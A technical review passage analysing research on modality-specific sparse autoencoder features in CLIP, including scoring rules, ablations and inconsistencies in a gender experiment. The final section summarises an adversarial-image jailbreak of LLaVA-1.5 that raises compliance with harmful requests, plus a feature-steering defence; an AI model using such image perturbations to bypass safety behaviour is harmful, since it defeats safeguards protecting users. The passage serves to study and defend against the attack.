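Skipping the empty pairs puts the three features as far apart as they can be. Counting the pairs as 0.5 moves every rare feature's score close to the middle. With the tiny number, the score mostly reflects how often a feature is active on images, so all rare features appear textual. Yan and colleagues removed the features that were never active, but their paper gives no rule for the empty pairs of the remaining features, so anyone who wants to reproduce their labels has to guess. The modality score avoids the problem because it divides only once per feature, and it doesn't need paired data.

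### Where to cut

Yan and colleagues score all features on about 15,000 pairs of web images and captions, then compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores. They call a feature text-dominant if its score is below $\mu-\sigma$, image-dominant if above $\mu+\sigma$, and cross-modal if in between.

These labels are relative to the other features in the same dictionary. If the scores average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a feature that scores 0.54 is text-dominant even though it is more active on images. Adding 0.1 to every score would change no label. An image-dominant feature is therefore one that leans more toward images than most features in its dictionary, and it could get a different label in another dictionary. In ordinary CLIP, 82% of the coordinates are reported as cross-modal and 14% as image-dominant. For the sparse autoencoder, the reported figures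 are 34% cross-modal, 46% image-dominant and 20% text-dominant. The autoencoder seems to separate the modalities more, but the two sets of percentages are relative to different score distributions.

The rule also misclassifies features when the separation between modalities is very strong. Suppose 60% of the features are active only on captions and 40% only on images. Their scores are then 0 and 1 respectively, with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.49, and the lower cut-off is −0.09. No score can be that low, so the rule classifies all the caption-only features as cross-modal.

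In any list of numbers, at most half can lie one or more standard deviations below the mean (Cantelli's inequality). In their check on CLIP's raw coordinates, Yan and colleagues list 554 text-dominant, 426 image-dominant and 44 cross-modal coordinates out of 1,024. The text-dominant group makes up 54%, which is more than the stated rule can produce. Either the check used a different cut-off, which the paper does not describe, or the counts contain an error.

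Dhimoïla and colleagues instead use fixed cut-offs, classifying a feature as text-only if its score is below 0.05, image-only if it is above 0.95, and bimodal in between. Most scores in their dictionaries are close to 0, 0.5 or 1, so moderate changes to the cut-offs make little difference. Because they square the coefficients, a score of 0.95 means a ratio of 19 to 1 in squared activity. A feature that is active equally often on both modalities reaches that score when its coefficients are about 4.4 times as large on images as on captions. Without squaring, the same feature would score only 0.81, so a reported cut-off needs to be accompanied by how the score was computed.

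Another approach is to compare what a feature responds to instead of how strongly it responds. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, studied a generative model, LLaVA-NeXT. For each feature they collected the five images and the five texts that activated it most, and a larger model wrote a short description of what each set had in common. They labeled the feature multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough, as measured by the text encoders of CLIP and ALIGN, another dual encoder. Among the first 5,000 features, 249 had descriptions for both images and texts. Of these, 223 counted as multimodal at a similarity threshold of 0.70, 132 at 0.80 and 23 at 0.90. This rule would not label the feature for dog photographs and train captions multimodal, but the count depends heavily on the threshold, and there is no principled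 way to choose it. They chose 0.80 as a compromise between coverage and consistency.

### One concept, two features

A model can encode a concept identically in both modalities even when its dictionary contains only single-modality features for it. Suppose, for example, that embeddings have two coordinates. The first is 1 for photographs and −1 for captions, and the second is 1 if there is a dog and 0 if not. The model then encodes "dog" in the second coordinate in both modalities.

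Consider the features $\max(0,\ x_1+x_2-1)$ and $\max(0,\ -x_1+x_2-1)$:

| Input | Embedding | First feature | Second feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph, dog | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Photograph, no dog | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Caption, dog | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Caption, no dog | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

One feature is active only on dog photographs and the other only on dog captions, so their modality scores are 1 and 0. A researcher who looked only at the scores would conclude that the model has separate visual and textual concepts of a dog.

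Training can favour this kind of split. Two dictionaries with zero bias can both reconstruct the table's four embeddings exactly. The shared dictionary has a "photograph" feature with direction (1, 0), a "caption" feature with direction (−1, 0) and a "dog" feature with direction (0, 1). The split dictionary has four features, one for each row of the table, and each feature's direction is the embedding in that row. A dog photograph activates two features in the shared dictionary ("photograph" and "dog") but only one in the split dictionary. An autoencoder limited to few active features will therefore do better with the split dictionary if it has room for a fourth direction. If TopK allows only one active feature, only the split dictionary still reconstructs all four embeddings exactly.

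The result of the ablation depends on the choice of dictionary. If every image-dominant feature is removed, the shared dictionary decodes a dog photograph to (0, 1), from which the dog can still be identified. The split dictionary decodes it to (0, 0), the same output as for a photograph without a dog. The test would therefore classify "dog" as cross-modal with the shared dictionary and visual with the split one, even though the embeddings are the same.

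A feature can be active in only one modality without pointing far towards it. The feature $\max(0,\ 0.1x_1+x_2-1)$ is active only on dog photographs, with coefficient 0.1, yet its encoder row (0.1, 1) is nearly at right angles to the first coordinate, with a cosine of about 0.1. Only the threshold of 1 separates the modalities, because $0.1x_1+x_2$ is 1.1 for dogs in photographs and 0.9 for dogs in text. The giraffe direction that narrowly misses the TopK cut on photographs works the same way.

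### How common single-modality features are

Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for this pattern in three dual encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2) and in AIMv2, a model trained to predict image patches and text in sequence. They trained the dictionaries on 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions. Their autoencoder uses BatchTopK, which keeps the highest activations across a batch of inputs, so some inputs get more active features than others. In all four models, the most common modality scores were 0 and 1, with a smaller cluster around 0.5.

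They then checked whether the feature directions themselves point towards one modality. For each feature, they projected the embeddings onto its direction and measured how accurately the projection distinguished images from captions. An accuracy of 1 means the direction separates the modalities, and 0.5 is chance. Many features scored close to 0.5, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though they were active almost exclusively on one modality. The features with the largest average coefficients tended to score close to 1.

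So there seem to be two kinds of single-modality feature, some that mark the modality and some that only happen to clear the threshold on one side. To connect the latter across modalities, Papadimitriou and colleagues define a bridge score for each pair of features:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z^{\text{img}}_i\, z^{\text{txt}}_j\big]\cdot (d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The first factor is large if feature $i$ is active on images whose captions activate feature $j$. The second is the cosine of the angle between their directions. Suppose the dictionary has an image-only dog feature and a caption-only dog feature, both with direction (0, 1). They get a high bridge score, which is correct because they mean the same thing. But in the split dictionary from the example, the dog features have directions (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are at right angles, so their bridge score is 0. Both features contain the same dog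 component, but their opposite modality components cancel it in the dot product. A high bridge score is therefore good evidence that two features share a meaning, but a low score is only weak evidence that they don't.

The number of visual and textual features also depends on the autoencoder's training data. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries on seven mixtures, from five images per caption to five captions per image. Image-heavy mixtures produced more image features, and text-heavy mixtures produced more text features. A figure such as "46% of the features are image-dominant" therefore partly reflects the training mixture. Judging by two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries, the mixture had much less effect on the features with the largest average coefficients. In a SigLIP2 dictionary of 4,096 features, 512 carried about 99% of the total coefficient weight, so a raw count mostly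 describes features that contribute little to the reconstruction.

In the generative model Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, some features are active on both image regions and text. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) found this in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* by training one dictionary on the model's image patches and text tokens, treating both as the same kind of unit. Features active on both did not always represent a clean concept. For example, one that seemed to stand for a park bench was also active on patches of grass.

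### An autoencoder trained to share

If sparsity can split a shared concept in two, a small push in the other direction might keep it whole. Dhimoïla and colleagues start from an assumption they call Iso-Energy: a concept that images and text really share should have the same mean squared coefficient in both. Their aligned autoencoder adds a term to the usual loss. For a batch of $b$ image–caption pairs with codes $z_i^{\text{img}}$ and $z_i^{\text{txt}}$,

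$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\big(z_i^{\text{img}},\, z_i^{\text{txt}}\big)$$

The extra term rewards codes that use the same features for an image and its caption. In the dog example, a dog photograph and a dog caption share no active features under the split dictionary, so the cosine between their codes is 0. Under the shared dictionary, each has two active features, one of which they share, and the cosine is 0.5.

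The extra term's weight $\beta$ is about 0.0001. In CLIP, smaller values had almost no effect, and values above 0.001 produced features that were active on every input. Such features easily satisfy the extra term because they make all codes alike. The chosen $\beta$ is the largest value that lowers the explained variance by less than 0.05.

The encoder also uses matching pursuit instead of TopK. It picks the feature that best matches the embedding, subtracts that feature's contribution, and then picks the best match for the remainder. It repeats this 20 times, so a feature that duplicates one already chosen will match little of the remainder.

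An autoencoder trained with a reward for shared features might learn some that aren't in the data. To test this, the authors built artificial embeddings from known directions, with similarity statistics that resemble CLIP's. In one dataset, the image and text versions of each shared concept had almost exactly the same direction, while in the other their directions clearly differed. On each dataset, they trained the aligned autoencoder and an otherwise identical one without the reward. They then measured the distance between the learned and true directions (lower is better) and how well the learned activation patterns matched the true ones (higher is better).

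| Artificial data | Autoencoder | Distance | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different directions for images and text | plain | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different directions for images and text | aligned | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Same direction for both | plain | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Same direction for both | aligned | 0.184 | 0.52 |

When the concepts had a separate direction for each modality, the extra alignment term made no real difference, so it did not create false shared features. When the concepts had one direction across modalities, the plain autoencoder learned single-modality features that did not exist in the data, and the aligned autoencoder did much better. The reconstruction error would not have revealed this failure, because all the autoencoders explained at least 99% of the variance.

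This result repeats the dog example on a larger scale, and is the best evidence that an ordinary sparse autoencoder can produce a modality split that isn't in the data. The experiment leaves out the range between its two cases, where the image and text versions of a concept point in similar but not identical directions. Each autoencoder also had exactly as many features as the artificial data contained, and nobody knows that number for CLIP. Even in the favourable case, the match was 0.52, far from full recovery.

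### Removing the single-modality features

For each of six dual encoders, Dhimoïla and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on a million embeddings from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. They then set every image-only and text-only feature to zero, decoded, and measured recall at 1, how often the correct match ranks first among 256 candidates. They averaged recall over searches for captions and searches for images, and used the full reconstruction as the baseline. They also tested the aligned version on COCO, which the autoencoders had not trained on. The table gives the loss in recall, where recall runs from 0 to 1.

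| Encoder | Plain, LAION | Aligned, LAION | Aligned, COCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.104 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.039 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.042 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| SigLIP | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.055 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.007 | −0.006 | 0.036 |

Removing the single-modality features lowered recall on LAION by at most about two points for five of the six aligned dictionaries. The smaller CLIP, the encoder that interpretability papers use most, lost 12.5 points. The paper concludes that these features are safe to remove and carry no cross-modal information. This conclusion is too strong for the smaller CLIP, and on COCO every encoder lost at least three points. The SigLIP2 result on LAION also means little, because its reconstructions matched only about 31% of pairs correctly before the features were removed.

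In several cases, reconstructing the embeddings lowered performance more than the ablation did. For the smaller CLIP, replacing the original embeddings with the aligned autoencoder's reconstructions lowered recall on COCO from 0.71 to 0.53 and accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with captions as the classifier, from 0.60 to 0.35. Removing the single-modality features then lowered ImageNet accuracy only to 0.34. The earlier 25 points of accuracy depended on information in the original embeddings that the dictionary did not reconstruct.

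The penalty does not explain everything either. TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders, trained on the smaller CLIP without any reward for sharing, lost about 0.05 when their single-modality features were removed, less than half of the aligned version's 0.12. With eight times as many features and 50 active instead of 20, TopK lost 0.024, BatchTopK 0.089 and the aligned version 0.052. The number of features removed was not held equal across dictionaries, so these results do not rank the methods. They do show that the plain matching-pursuit autoencoder's large loss (0.22) comes partly from matching pursuit itself, and that the aligned autoencoder mostly repairs a problem in the method it is built on.

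A short calculation shows why retrieval is insensitive to details that only images carry. Split an image embedding into a modality-specific part $\omega$ and a shared part $\gamma$. Its preference for caption $y_1$ over caption $y_2$ is

$$(\omega+\gamma)\cdot(y_1-y_2) = \gamma\cdot(y_1-y_2)+\omega\cdot(y_1-y_2)$$

If $\omega$ is orthogonal to the captions, the last term is zero and removing $\omega$ cannot change the ranking. The paper proves this and finds that visual and textual information is nearly orthogonal in practice.

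### Features that act as modality offsets

Some single-modality features barely describe an input's content. Dhimoïla and colleagues found a small group of these features in each modality, with very large coefficients. The directions within a group are nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 in the text group they plotted. No two features in a group are active on the same input. The text group's features are active on 46% of all inputs between them. Half the inputs are captions, so about nine captions in ten activate exactly one feature from the group.

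In effect, the autoencoder has split one constant offset, or bias, among the features in each group. This offset is the average difference between the group's modality and the rest. Some of these features have top examples that look meaningful, such as news headlines, or logos and covers. But because the features' directions are so similar, this content can account for only a small part of what each feature adds.

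The offsets explain most of the modality gap. Removing the single-modality features in the smaller CLIP shrank the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding from 0.72 to 0.04, and a linear classifier could no longer tell the modalities apart. A stricter test tried to distinguish images from captions using only each one's distance to its tenth-nearest image. Its accuracy was 1.00 before the removal and 0.63 after it, where 0.50 is chance. Subtracting each modality's average instead gave 0.99. So removing the features merges the image and text embeddings far better than a constant shift does, though not completely. The shift was better for retrieval, raising recall on LAION by 0.010 on average over the six encoders, while removing the features lowered it by 0.026.

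Zero-ablating a group of offsets can create a state that no caption produces, even if zeroing any one of them seems mild. Suppose 20 text offsets are each active on 5% of captions, with at least one active on every caption. Each is usually zero, but all 20 are never zero at once. Mean ablation instead sets each offset to its average over captions, and these averages add up to roughly the usual offset because the directions are nearly the same. A large drop under zero-ablation that disappears under mean ablation would suggest that the readout depended on the offset and not on the concept.

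It is unclear how general these groups are. The paper reports them in every encoder tested, but only for matching-pursuit autoencoders, which it notes may tend to learn duplicates of features with large coefficients. In a TopK dictionary, the offset may end up in a single always-active feature or be absorbed into many others.

### Where the two teams disagree

Both teams agree that images and text share directions of meaning and that a few strong features mark the modality. They disagree about which features connect the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that most features are active on one modality, and that an image-only feature and a text-only feature with similar directions can together form a bridge between images and text. Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that shared features carry the cross-modal information, and that the single-modality features in their aligned dictionaries hold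 mostly offsets and details that belong to one modality. Most features in their dictionaries are shared.

Some of this comes from differences in method. One team trained on COCO and the other on LAION, and one averaged the coefficients while the other averaged their squares. More importantly, the aligned autoencoder is rewarded for finding shared features, so finding them is weak evidence about CLIP. The tests on artificial data are good evidence that the reward does no harm when there are no shared features. On real embeddings, though, reconstruction quality is too similar to show which dictionary is right. For the smaller CLIP, the aligned version explained 84% of the variance and the plain one 86%, and for the other encoders the two were within about a percentage point of each other.

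Dhimoïla and colleagues also adapted the bridge score to measure the ratio of alignment involving at least one shared feature to alignment involving only single-modality features. The extra term raised this ratio in all six encoders, from 0.33 to 4.2 in the smaller CLIP and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in the others. For BatchTopK, the method Papadimitriou and colleagues used, the ratio on the smaller CLIP was 0.97, so bridges between single-modality features accounted for about half of the total. Removing those features lowered recall by only 0.05. This counts against the idea that such bridges are essential for matching, but it comes from one encoder and one dictionary size, and recall fell by 0.089 with the larger BatchTopK dictionary.

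A more direct test would be to replace each pair of single-modality features that has a high bridge score with one shared feature, then retrain the encoder on the same data. If the reconstruction and the recall stayed the same, the split would be a by-product of sparsity, as in the dog example. If they got worse, the image-only and text-only features would contain different information. Neither team reports such an experiment.

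Besides their caveat about reconstructions, Dhimoïla and colleagues list two limits of their work: the results depend on the choice of $\beta$, and it is unknown whether the same structure exists in generative models or in models that mix the modalities through attention. Their retrieval test also leaves open whether CLIP encodes "woman" visually. To settle that, one would need to zero the image-dominant features in both an ordinary and an aligned dictionary, and use the same classifier each time to predict gender from the photographs. If the classifier's accuracy dropped a lot with the ordinary dictionary but only a little with the aligned one, the large drop would be due to how the ordinary dictionary split a shared concept. Yan and colleagues used an ordinary TopK dictionary, which was not trained to share features between images and text.

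## The gender experiment in CLIP

Yan, Cui and colleagues first reported in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (2025) that CLIP relies more on image-dominant features to recognise women and more on text-dominant features to recognise men. In July 2026 Yan and colleagues published a revised version, *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, with identical figures for women and for men. But it omits a table of results for the two genders together, which readers need to see that the separate figures don't add up.

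### Checking the labels on COCO

Before turning to gender, Yan and colleagues tested whether their labels identify coordinates that matter for classification. They zeroed one labelled group of raw coordinates at a time in CLIP ViT-H/14, a large version of the model trained on LAION, and measured the accuracy of a logistic regression on COCO images or captions. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen coordinates. With nothing zeroed, accuracy was 77.6% on images and 71.3% on captions.

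In the table, the excess loss is the accuracy after random removal minus the accuracy after removing the labelled group, in percentage points.

| Removed | Images, group | Images, random | Excess loss | Captions, group | Captions, random | Excess loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 426 image-dominant | 75.0 | 75.7 | 0.7 | 70.2 | 69.4 | −0.8 |
| 554 text-dominant | 76.0 | 75.6 | −0.4 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 1.0 |
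| 44 cross-modal | 76.9 | 77.3 | 0.4 | 71.2 | 71.0 | −0.2 |

The signs are the ones the labels predict. Removing image-dominant coordinates hurt image classification 0.7 points more than removing random ones, and removing text-dominant coordinates hurt caption classification 1.0 point more. Each group did less harm than random coordinates on the other modality. (Yan and colleagues also print a column of accuracy changes, but some entries don't match the accuracies beside them. For example, the fall from 77.6 to 76.0 appears as 1.0%.)

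The effects are small. Zeroing 554 random coordinates, more than half of the embedding, lowered accuracy by only about two points, so the rest of the embedding holds most of what the classifier needs. A drop in this test therefore measures only what the remaining coordinates can't replace. The 0.7-point excess is also hard to distinguish from noise. Yan and colleagues report, in an appendix section on a different experiment, that they ran each experiment five times and that accuracies had a relative standard deviation below 3%. At 75.7% accuracy, that means less than 2.3 points. The true spread may be far smaller, but the published limit doesn't rule out that the excess is due to chance.

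The COCO check also uses a different model and different units from the gender test, which zeroes sparse features in a smaller CLIP from OpenAI. (The appendix describes that model as ViT-B/32 "with ResNet50", but these are two different image encoders. The 1,024 coordinates suggest ResNet-50, since OpenAI's ResNet-50 version outputs 1,024 numbers and its ViT-B/32 version outputs 512.) So at best the COCO check supports the scoring method, but it doesn't test the labels of the features that the gender test removes.

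Yan and colleagues checked the sparse features' labels in a different way. For each feature, they used a separate image model to embed the 20 images that activated it most, then measured how much more similar these images were to each other than random images are. They did the same with captions and a separate text model. If the labels are right, the images should be more similar for image-dominant features than for text-dominant ones, and the captions should be more similar for text-dominant features.

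The difference in relative similarity was 0.146 in the expected direction for captions but only 0.005 for images, where the average sparse feature scored 0.17. The 2025 preprint reported 0.439 for captions and 0.135 for images, and the revised version doesn't explain the change. The final numbers give reasonable support for the text-dominant label but very little for the image-dominant one, which the claim about women depends on.

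### Group sizes that the rule cannot produce

Another problem with the COCO check is that its text-dominant group is larger than the stated cut-off of one standard deviation allows. Under that cut-off, all 554 text-dominant scores would lie more than one standard deviation below the mean. To balance them, the 426 image-dominant scores would have to average about 1.2 standard deviations above it, even if every cross-modal score were as high as the rule permits. The squared deviations would then add up to at least 1,164 variances, but the squared deviations of 1,024 scores always add up to exactly 1,024 variances.

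Yan and colleagues may have used a cut-off closer to the mean. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a middle group of 44 would need cut-offs about 0.05 standard deviations from the mean, and "image-dominant" would mean little more than "above average". In the reported figures, 82% of the smaller CLIP's coordinates are cross-modal, against 4% in the COCO check. Cut-offs so close to the mean would put many coordinates with almost no lean toward image or text into the two one-sided groups, which could be one reason the excess losses are so small.

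### How the gender test works

The photographs and captions came from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with captions derived from their alt text. The dataset has no gender labels, so Yan and colleagues ran an image classifier over the validation set and used its output to label each photograph and its caption.

The classifier, touchtech's *fashion-images-gender-age-vit-large-patch16-224-in21k-v3*, is a vision transformer fine-tuned on fashion images. Its model card reports 99.6% accuracy on its own evaluation set, and the section on intended uses and limitations is empty. Nobody seems to have measured its accuracy on web photographs of athletes, politicians or crowds. An accuracy of 83% in the gender test means 83% agreement with this classifier.

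The labels are a bigger problem for captions. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) includes a picture of someone an image classifier labels as a woman, with the caption "archery bow and arrow aim". The caption doesn't mention gender, so a method could only guess the label from the caption's topic. In another example, the classifier's output is "woman" but the caption describes a male doctor asleep on a couch. A readout that correctly identifies the gender in that caption will be scored as wrong.

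This limits caption accuracy, which the preprint reports as 70.9%. A readout that was always right on captions that state the gender and guessed on the rest would reach that accuracy if only about 42% of captions stated it. On captions, the test therefore partly measures how well topics such as sport or fashion predict the gender of the person in the picture.

Yan and colleagues then encoded each photograph and each caption with CLIP and the sparse autoencoder, which gives 1,024 coefficients, at most 32 of them active. A photograph usually has different numbers of image-dominant and text-dominant features, so to keep the edits comparable, the researchers took the smaller number and zeroed that many features from each group. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random features.

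If a photograph has nine active image-dominant features and four active text-dominant ones, the test would zero four of each, so "without image-dominant features" would still leave five in place. The paper doesn't explain which four are zeroed. It also doesn't explain where the random features come from, which matters more in a sparse code than in raw coordinates because four features drawn from all 1,024 would usually all be inactive already, and zeroing them would do nothing. The random control did lower accuracy, so it probably drew from active features or zeroed a much larger number.

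The example photographs raise another question about the size of the edit. Yan and colleagues show seven pictures of women in which 14 to 26% of the most active features are image-dominant, compared with 46% of features in the whole dictionary. One would expect a photograph to activate image-dominant features more often than a random draw from the dictionary would, not less. Seven pictures are few, but they suggest that most of a photograph's strongest features lie outside the group that the test removes.

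Ordinary image and text classifiers don't accept a list of altered coefficients as input, so in the last step Yan and colleagues compared each list with a "female" and a "male" reference and assigned the label of the nearer one. In the preprint, the references are embeddings of female and male inputs. In the revised version, they come from a randomly selected female and male image on which the fashion classifier was confident, and a vision transformer and a sentence-embedding model encode both the altered features and the references. It is unclear how those two models, which take images and sentences, can process a list of 1,024 coefficients. If there is only one reference image per gender, a different random choice could also change the accuracy by several points.

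### Results for both genders together

The preprint has the full table for all inputs, in percent.

| Input | Nothing removed | Image-dominant removed | Text-dominant removed | Random removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 83.4 | 78.5 | 82.8 | 81.5 |
| Captions | 70.9 | 70.9 | 63.9 | 69.9 |

Removing image-dominant features from photographs lowered the score by 4.9 points, 3.0 more than removing random features did. Removing text-dominant features from captions lowered it by 7.0 points, 6.0 more than random. Both effects are larger than on COCO. The column heading "Ori-Acc" suggests that the scores are accuracies, but the table caption describes them as probabilities of the original gender label.

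The two remaining cells show that the labels fit the activity of the features, but they don't show where CLIP encodes gender. Removing image-dominant features left the captions at exactly 70.9%, but these features are by definition mostly inactive on captions, so zeroing them there changes little, whatever they encode. Photographs lost 0.6 points without their text-dominant features for the same reason.

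The revised version gives only the two starting accuracies: 83.4% for photographs, as before, and 73.4% for captions, instead of 70.9%. Yan and colleagues' anonymous review manuscript already had the 73.4% figure. If they had rerun the caption experiment and the starting accuracy had risen by 2.5 points, the separate results for women's and men's captions would almost certainly have changed too, but they are the same. A misprint is more likely (73.4 differs from 83.4 by one digit), though they may have corrected only the starting accuracy. The calculations below use 70.9% because it is in the same table as the other caption results.

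### Results for women and men

The evidence for the headline claim is a table of four numbers, which Yan and colleagues describe as changes in classification accuracy in percent.

| Label | Photographs without image-dominant features | Captions without text-dominant features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female | 17.65 | 7.27 |
| Male | 5.64 | 28.67 |

They conclude that feminine concepts are mainly in image-dominant features, and that the removal of text-dominant features affects male concepts more.

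These numbers conflict with the results for both genders together. Pooled accuracy is the average of women's and men's accuracy, weighted by how many of each there are. If $p$ is the share of women, the pooled loss is

$$L = p\,L_{\text{female}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{male}}$$

so it has to lie between the loss for women and the loss for men. On photographs the pooled loss is 4.9 points, which is below both 17.65 and 5.64. On captions it is 7.0 points, which is below both 7.27 and 28.67. No mixture of women and men can produce this if all four numbers are losses in percentage points.

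The numbers could also be percentages of each gender's original accuracy. The pooled loss on photographs is 4.9/83.4, or 5.9%, which lies between 5.64% and 17.65%. But then women would have to make up only 2% of the correctly classified photographs and 88% of the correctly classified captions. Since every caption belongs to one of the photographs, these two shares can't both be close to the truth.

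The simplest way out is that one change in each column is a gain. The table's heading refers to changes, with no signs, so this is compatible with what Yan and colleagues printed, even though they describe the effects as degradation. Suppose the sample has as many women as men and the readout starts out equally accurate on both. Treat the four numbers as relative changes, with a gain for men on photographs and a gain for women on captions:

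| Input | Start, each gender | Women after | Men after | Average after | Reported pooled accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 83.4 | 68.7 | 88.1 | 78.4 | 78.5 |
| Captions | 70.9 | 76.1 | 50.6 | 63.3 | 63.9 |

The averages come within 0.1 points of the reported figure for photographs and 0.6 for captions. This is a reconstruction, and Yan and colleagues would have to confirm it. But it fits both columns with one simple assumption about the sample, while reading all four numbers as losses would fit either column only with an implausible mixture.

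### A shifted boundary

A gain for one gender would change the meaning of the result, because it would suggest that the edit moved the boundary between the two answers. Suppose a readout gets 83 of 100 photographs of women right and 83 of 100 photographs of men. An edit then makes every photograph look a little less like "female", so 18 photographs of women become errors and 6 misclassified photographs of men become correct. The readout is now right on 65 women and 89 men. A table without signs would show a change of 18 for women and 6 for men, as if the removed features mattered three times as much for recognising women.

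Yan and colleagues come close to predicting this in the preprint, writing that removing image-dominant features from a picture of a woman may lead a two-way classifier to label her male. If the classifier labels a person male when feminine features are absent, then removing those features should also correct the labels of some photographs of men that it had misclassified as women.

A readout that picks the nearer of two references is especially prone to this kind of shift. With altered features $z$ and references $r_f$ and $r_m$, the readout answers "female" if

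$$z\cdot(r_f - r_m) > \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert r_f\rVert^2 - \lVert r_m\rVert^2\big)$$

Zeroing features in $z$ changes the left side but not the right side, which is the boundary. As a made-up example, let the female reference be (1, 1) and the male reference (0, 0). The readout then labels an image female when its two coefficients add up to more than 1. A photograph of a woman has coefficients (0.7, 0.8), which add up to 1.5, and a photograph of a man has (0.5, 0.2), which add up to 0.7, so both labels are correct. Zeroing the first feature leaves 0.8 and 0.2. Both are below 1, so the readout labels both people male, although the second feature still separates them as clearly as before. Zeroing the first feature in the references as well moves the boundary to 0.5, and both labels are correct again.

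Removing features at random can also cause a shift. As more coefficients go to zero, $z$ approaches the origin and the readout approaches a constant answer, the label of the shorter reference vector. If the male reference is shorter, any large enough removal would lower accuracy on women and raise it on men. A separate random control for each gender would reveal this, but Yan and colleagues report the control only for both genders combined.

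A measure that doesn't depend on where the boundary is can distinguish a moved boundary from lost information. The usual choice is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen photograph of a woman gets a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen photograph of a man. The AUC is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a perfect score, and it doesn't change if every photograph's score drops by the same amount.

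If the scores of women and men follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC in the made-up case with 65 and 89 is 0.91 before the edit and 0.87 after it. With the boundary back in its best place, the readout would get 79 of 100 right for each gender. Most of the apparent damage to women would disappear, leaving a loss of four points for each gender. On captions, the reconstructed accuracies of 76.1 and 50.6 give an AUC of 0.70, down from 0.78, and a best accuracy of about 64% for each gender. There the loss of information would be real and would account for nearly all of the pooled drop, but it would not be specific to men.

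None of this shows that a shift happened. The bell curves and the equal starting accuracies are assumptions, and Yan and colleagues don't publish the scores needed to compute the AUC. A real asymmetry is also possible. If the dictionary has a feature for long dresses and nothing comparable for men, removing the dress feature would cause errors on some photographs of women without affecting those of men. That would explain a large change for women, but not how the pooled loss can be smaller than the change for men.

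### Is "female" visual and "male" textual?

Even with the signs settled, the comparison behind the paper's interpretation uses different inputs for the two groups of features. When it splits the results by gender, the paper removes image-dominant features only from photographs and text-dominant features only from captions. The 17.65 for women therefore comes from photographs and the 7.27 from captions. The first number could be larger because the two inputs differ in starting accuracy, in the encoder behind the readout or in how well the labels fit. To claim that a photograph of a woman depends more on image-dominant features than on text-dominant ones, the paper would have to remove each group from the same photographs of women.

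The four numbers do allow a fair comparison of women with men within one modality. Removing image-dominant features changed the result on photographs three times as much for women as for men, and removing text-dominant features changed the result on captions four times as much for men as for women. Both comparisons hold despite the problem with the signs. But if the signs are opposite, the comparisons describe the direction in which the edit pushed the readout, which was towards "male" for photographs and towards "female" for captions.

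The qualitative evidence points to clothing and sport. When Yan and colleagues ordered the seven photographs of women by their share of image-dominant features, those at the upper end showed more stereotypically feminine details, such as a backless skirt and hair accessories. Photographs of a politician and a doctor were in the middle, and one of a pair of legs in sports shoes was at the lower end. They also grouped captions with the male label by their share of text-dominant features and listed the most frequent words in each group, after removing words such as "he" and "man". These included "party", "comedian" and "artist" at a share of 0.10, and "player", "football", "basketball" and "team" at 0.24.

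The paper notes that these trends match social stereotypes and also suggests a less direct explanation for the result on men. If text-dominant features respond to sports vocabulary, and men appear in sports captions more often than women, then removing those features takes away a clue to the person's gender. The readout would get worse on men's captions even if the model represents "man" in quite different features. Because the analysis leaves out the words that state gender, it can't show which features respond to them. There is also no matching list for women's captions, so we can't tell whether sports words increase with text-dominant features there too.

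The source of the labels could produce a similar effect for women. The test uses a classifier trained on fashion images both to label the photographs and to choose the references. That classifier probably relies on clothing, and image-dominant features seem to capture details of clothing. Part of the result for women may therefore arise because image-dominant features encode the cues the classifier uses.

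### Other edits with the same labels

Yan and colleagues also used their labels in two experiments that replace features instead of zeroing them. These bear on the question because in both, text-dominant features matter for information that came from an image.

One experiment concerns attacks on LLaVA-1.5. For each of 50 harmful requests, the researchers altered a harmless landscape picture until its embedding was close to that of an image showing the request in writing. LLaVA then complied in 73.26% of attempts, compared with 10.00% when the landscape was unaltered. As a defence, they moved the picture's features towards those of a picture containing a friendly phrase such as "peace and love". They changed only one group of features at a time, and the same number from each group.

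| Features changed | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 73.26% |
| Image-dominant | 62.71% |
| Random | 54.28% |
| Cross-modal | 35.44% |
| Text-dominant | 24.89% |

Changing text-dominant features blocked most attacks, and changing image-dominant features did less than changing random ones. The gap between the groups is far larger than any in the COCO check. But the harmful content was writing inside a picture, so it was likely to appear in the features that respond to captions. The experiment gives good evidence that CLIP's image encoder activates text-dominant features for written words, but little evidence about which features it activates for a face or a dress.

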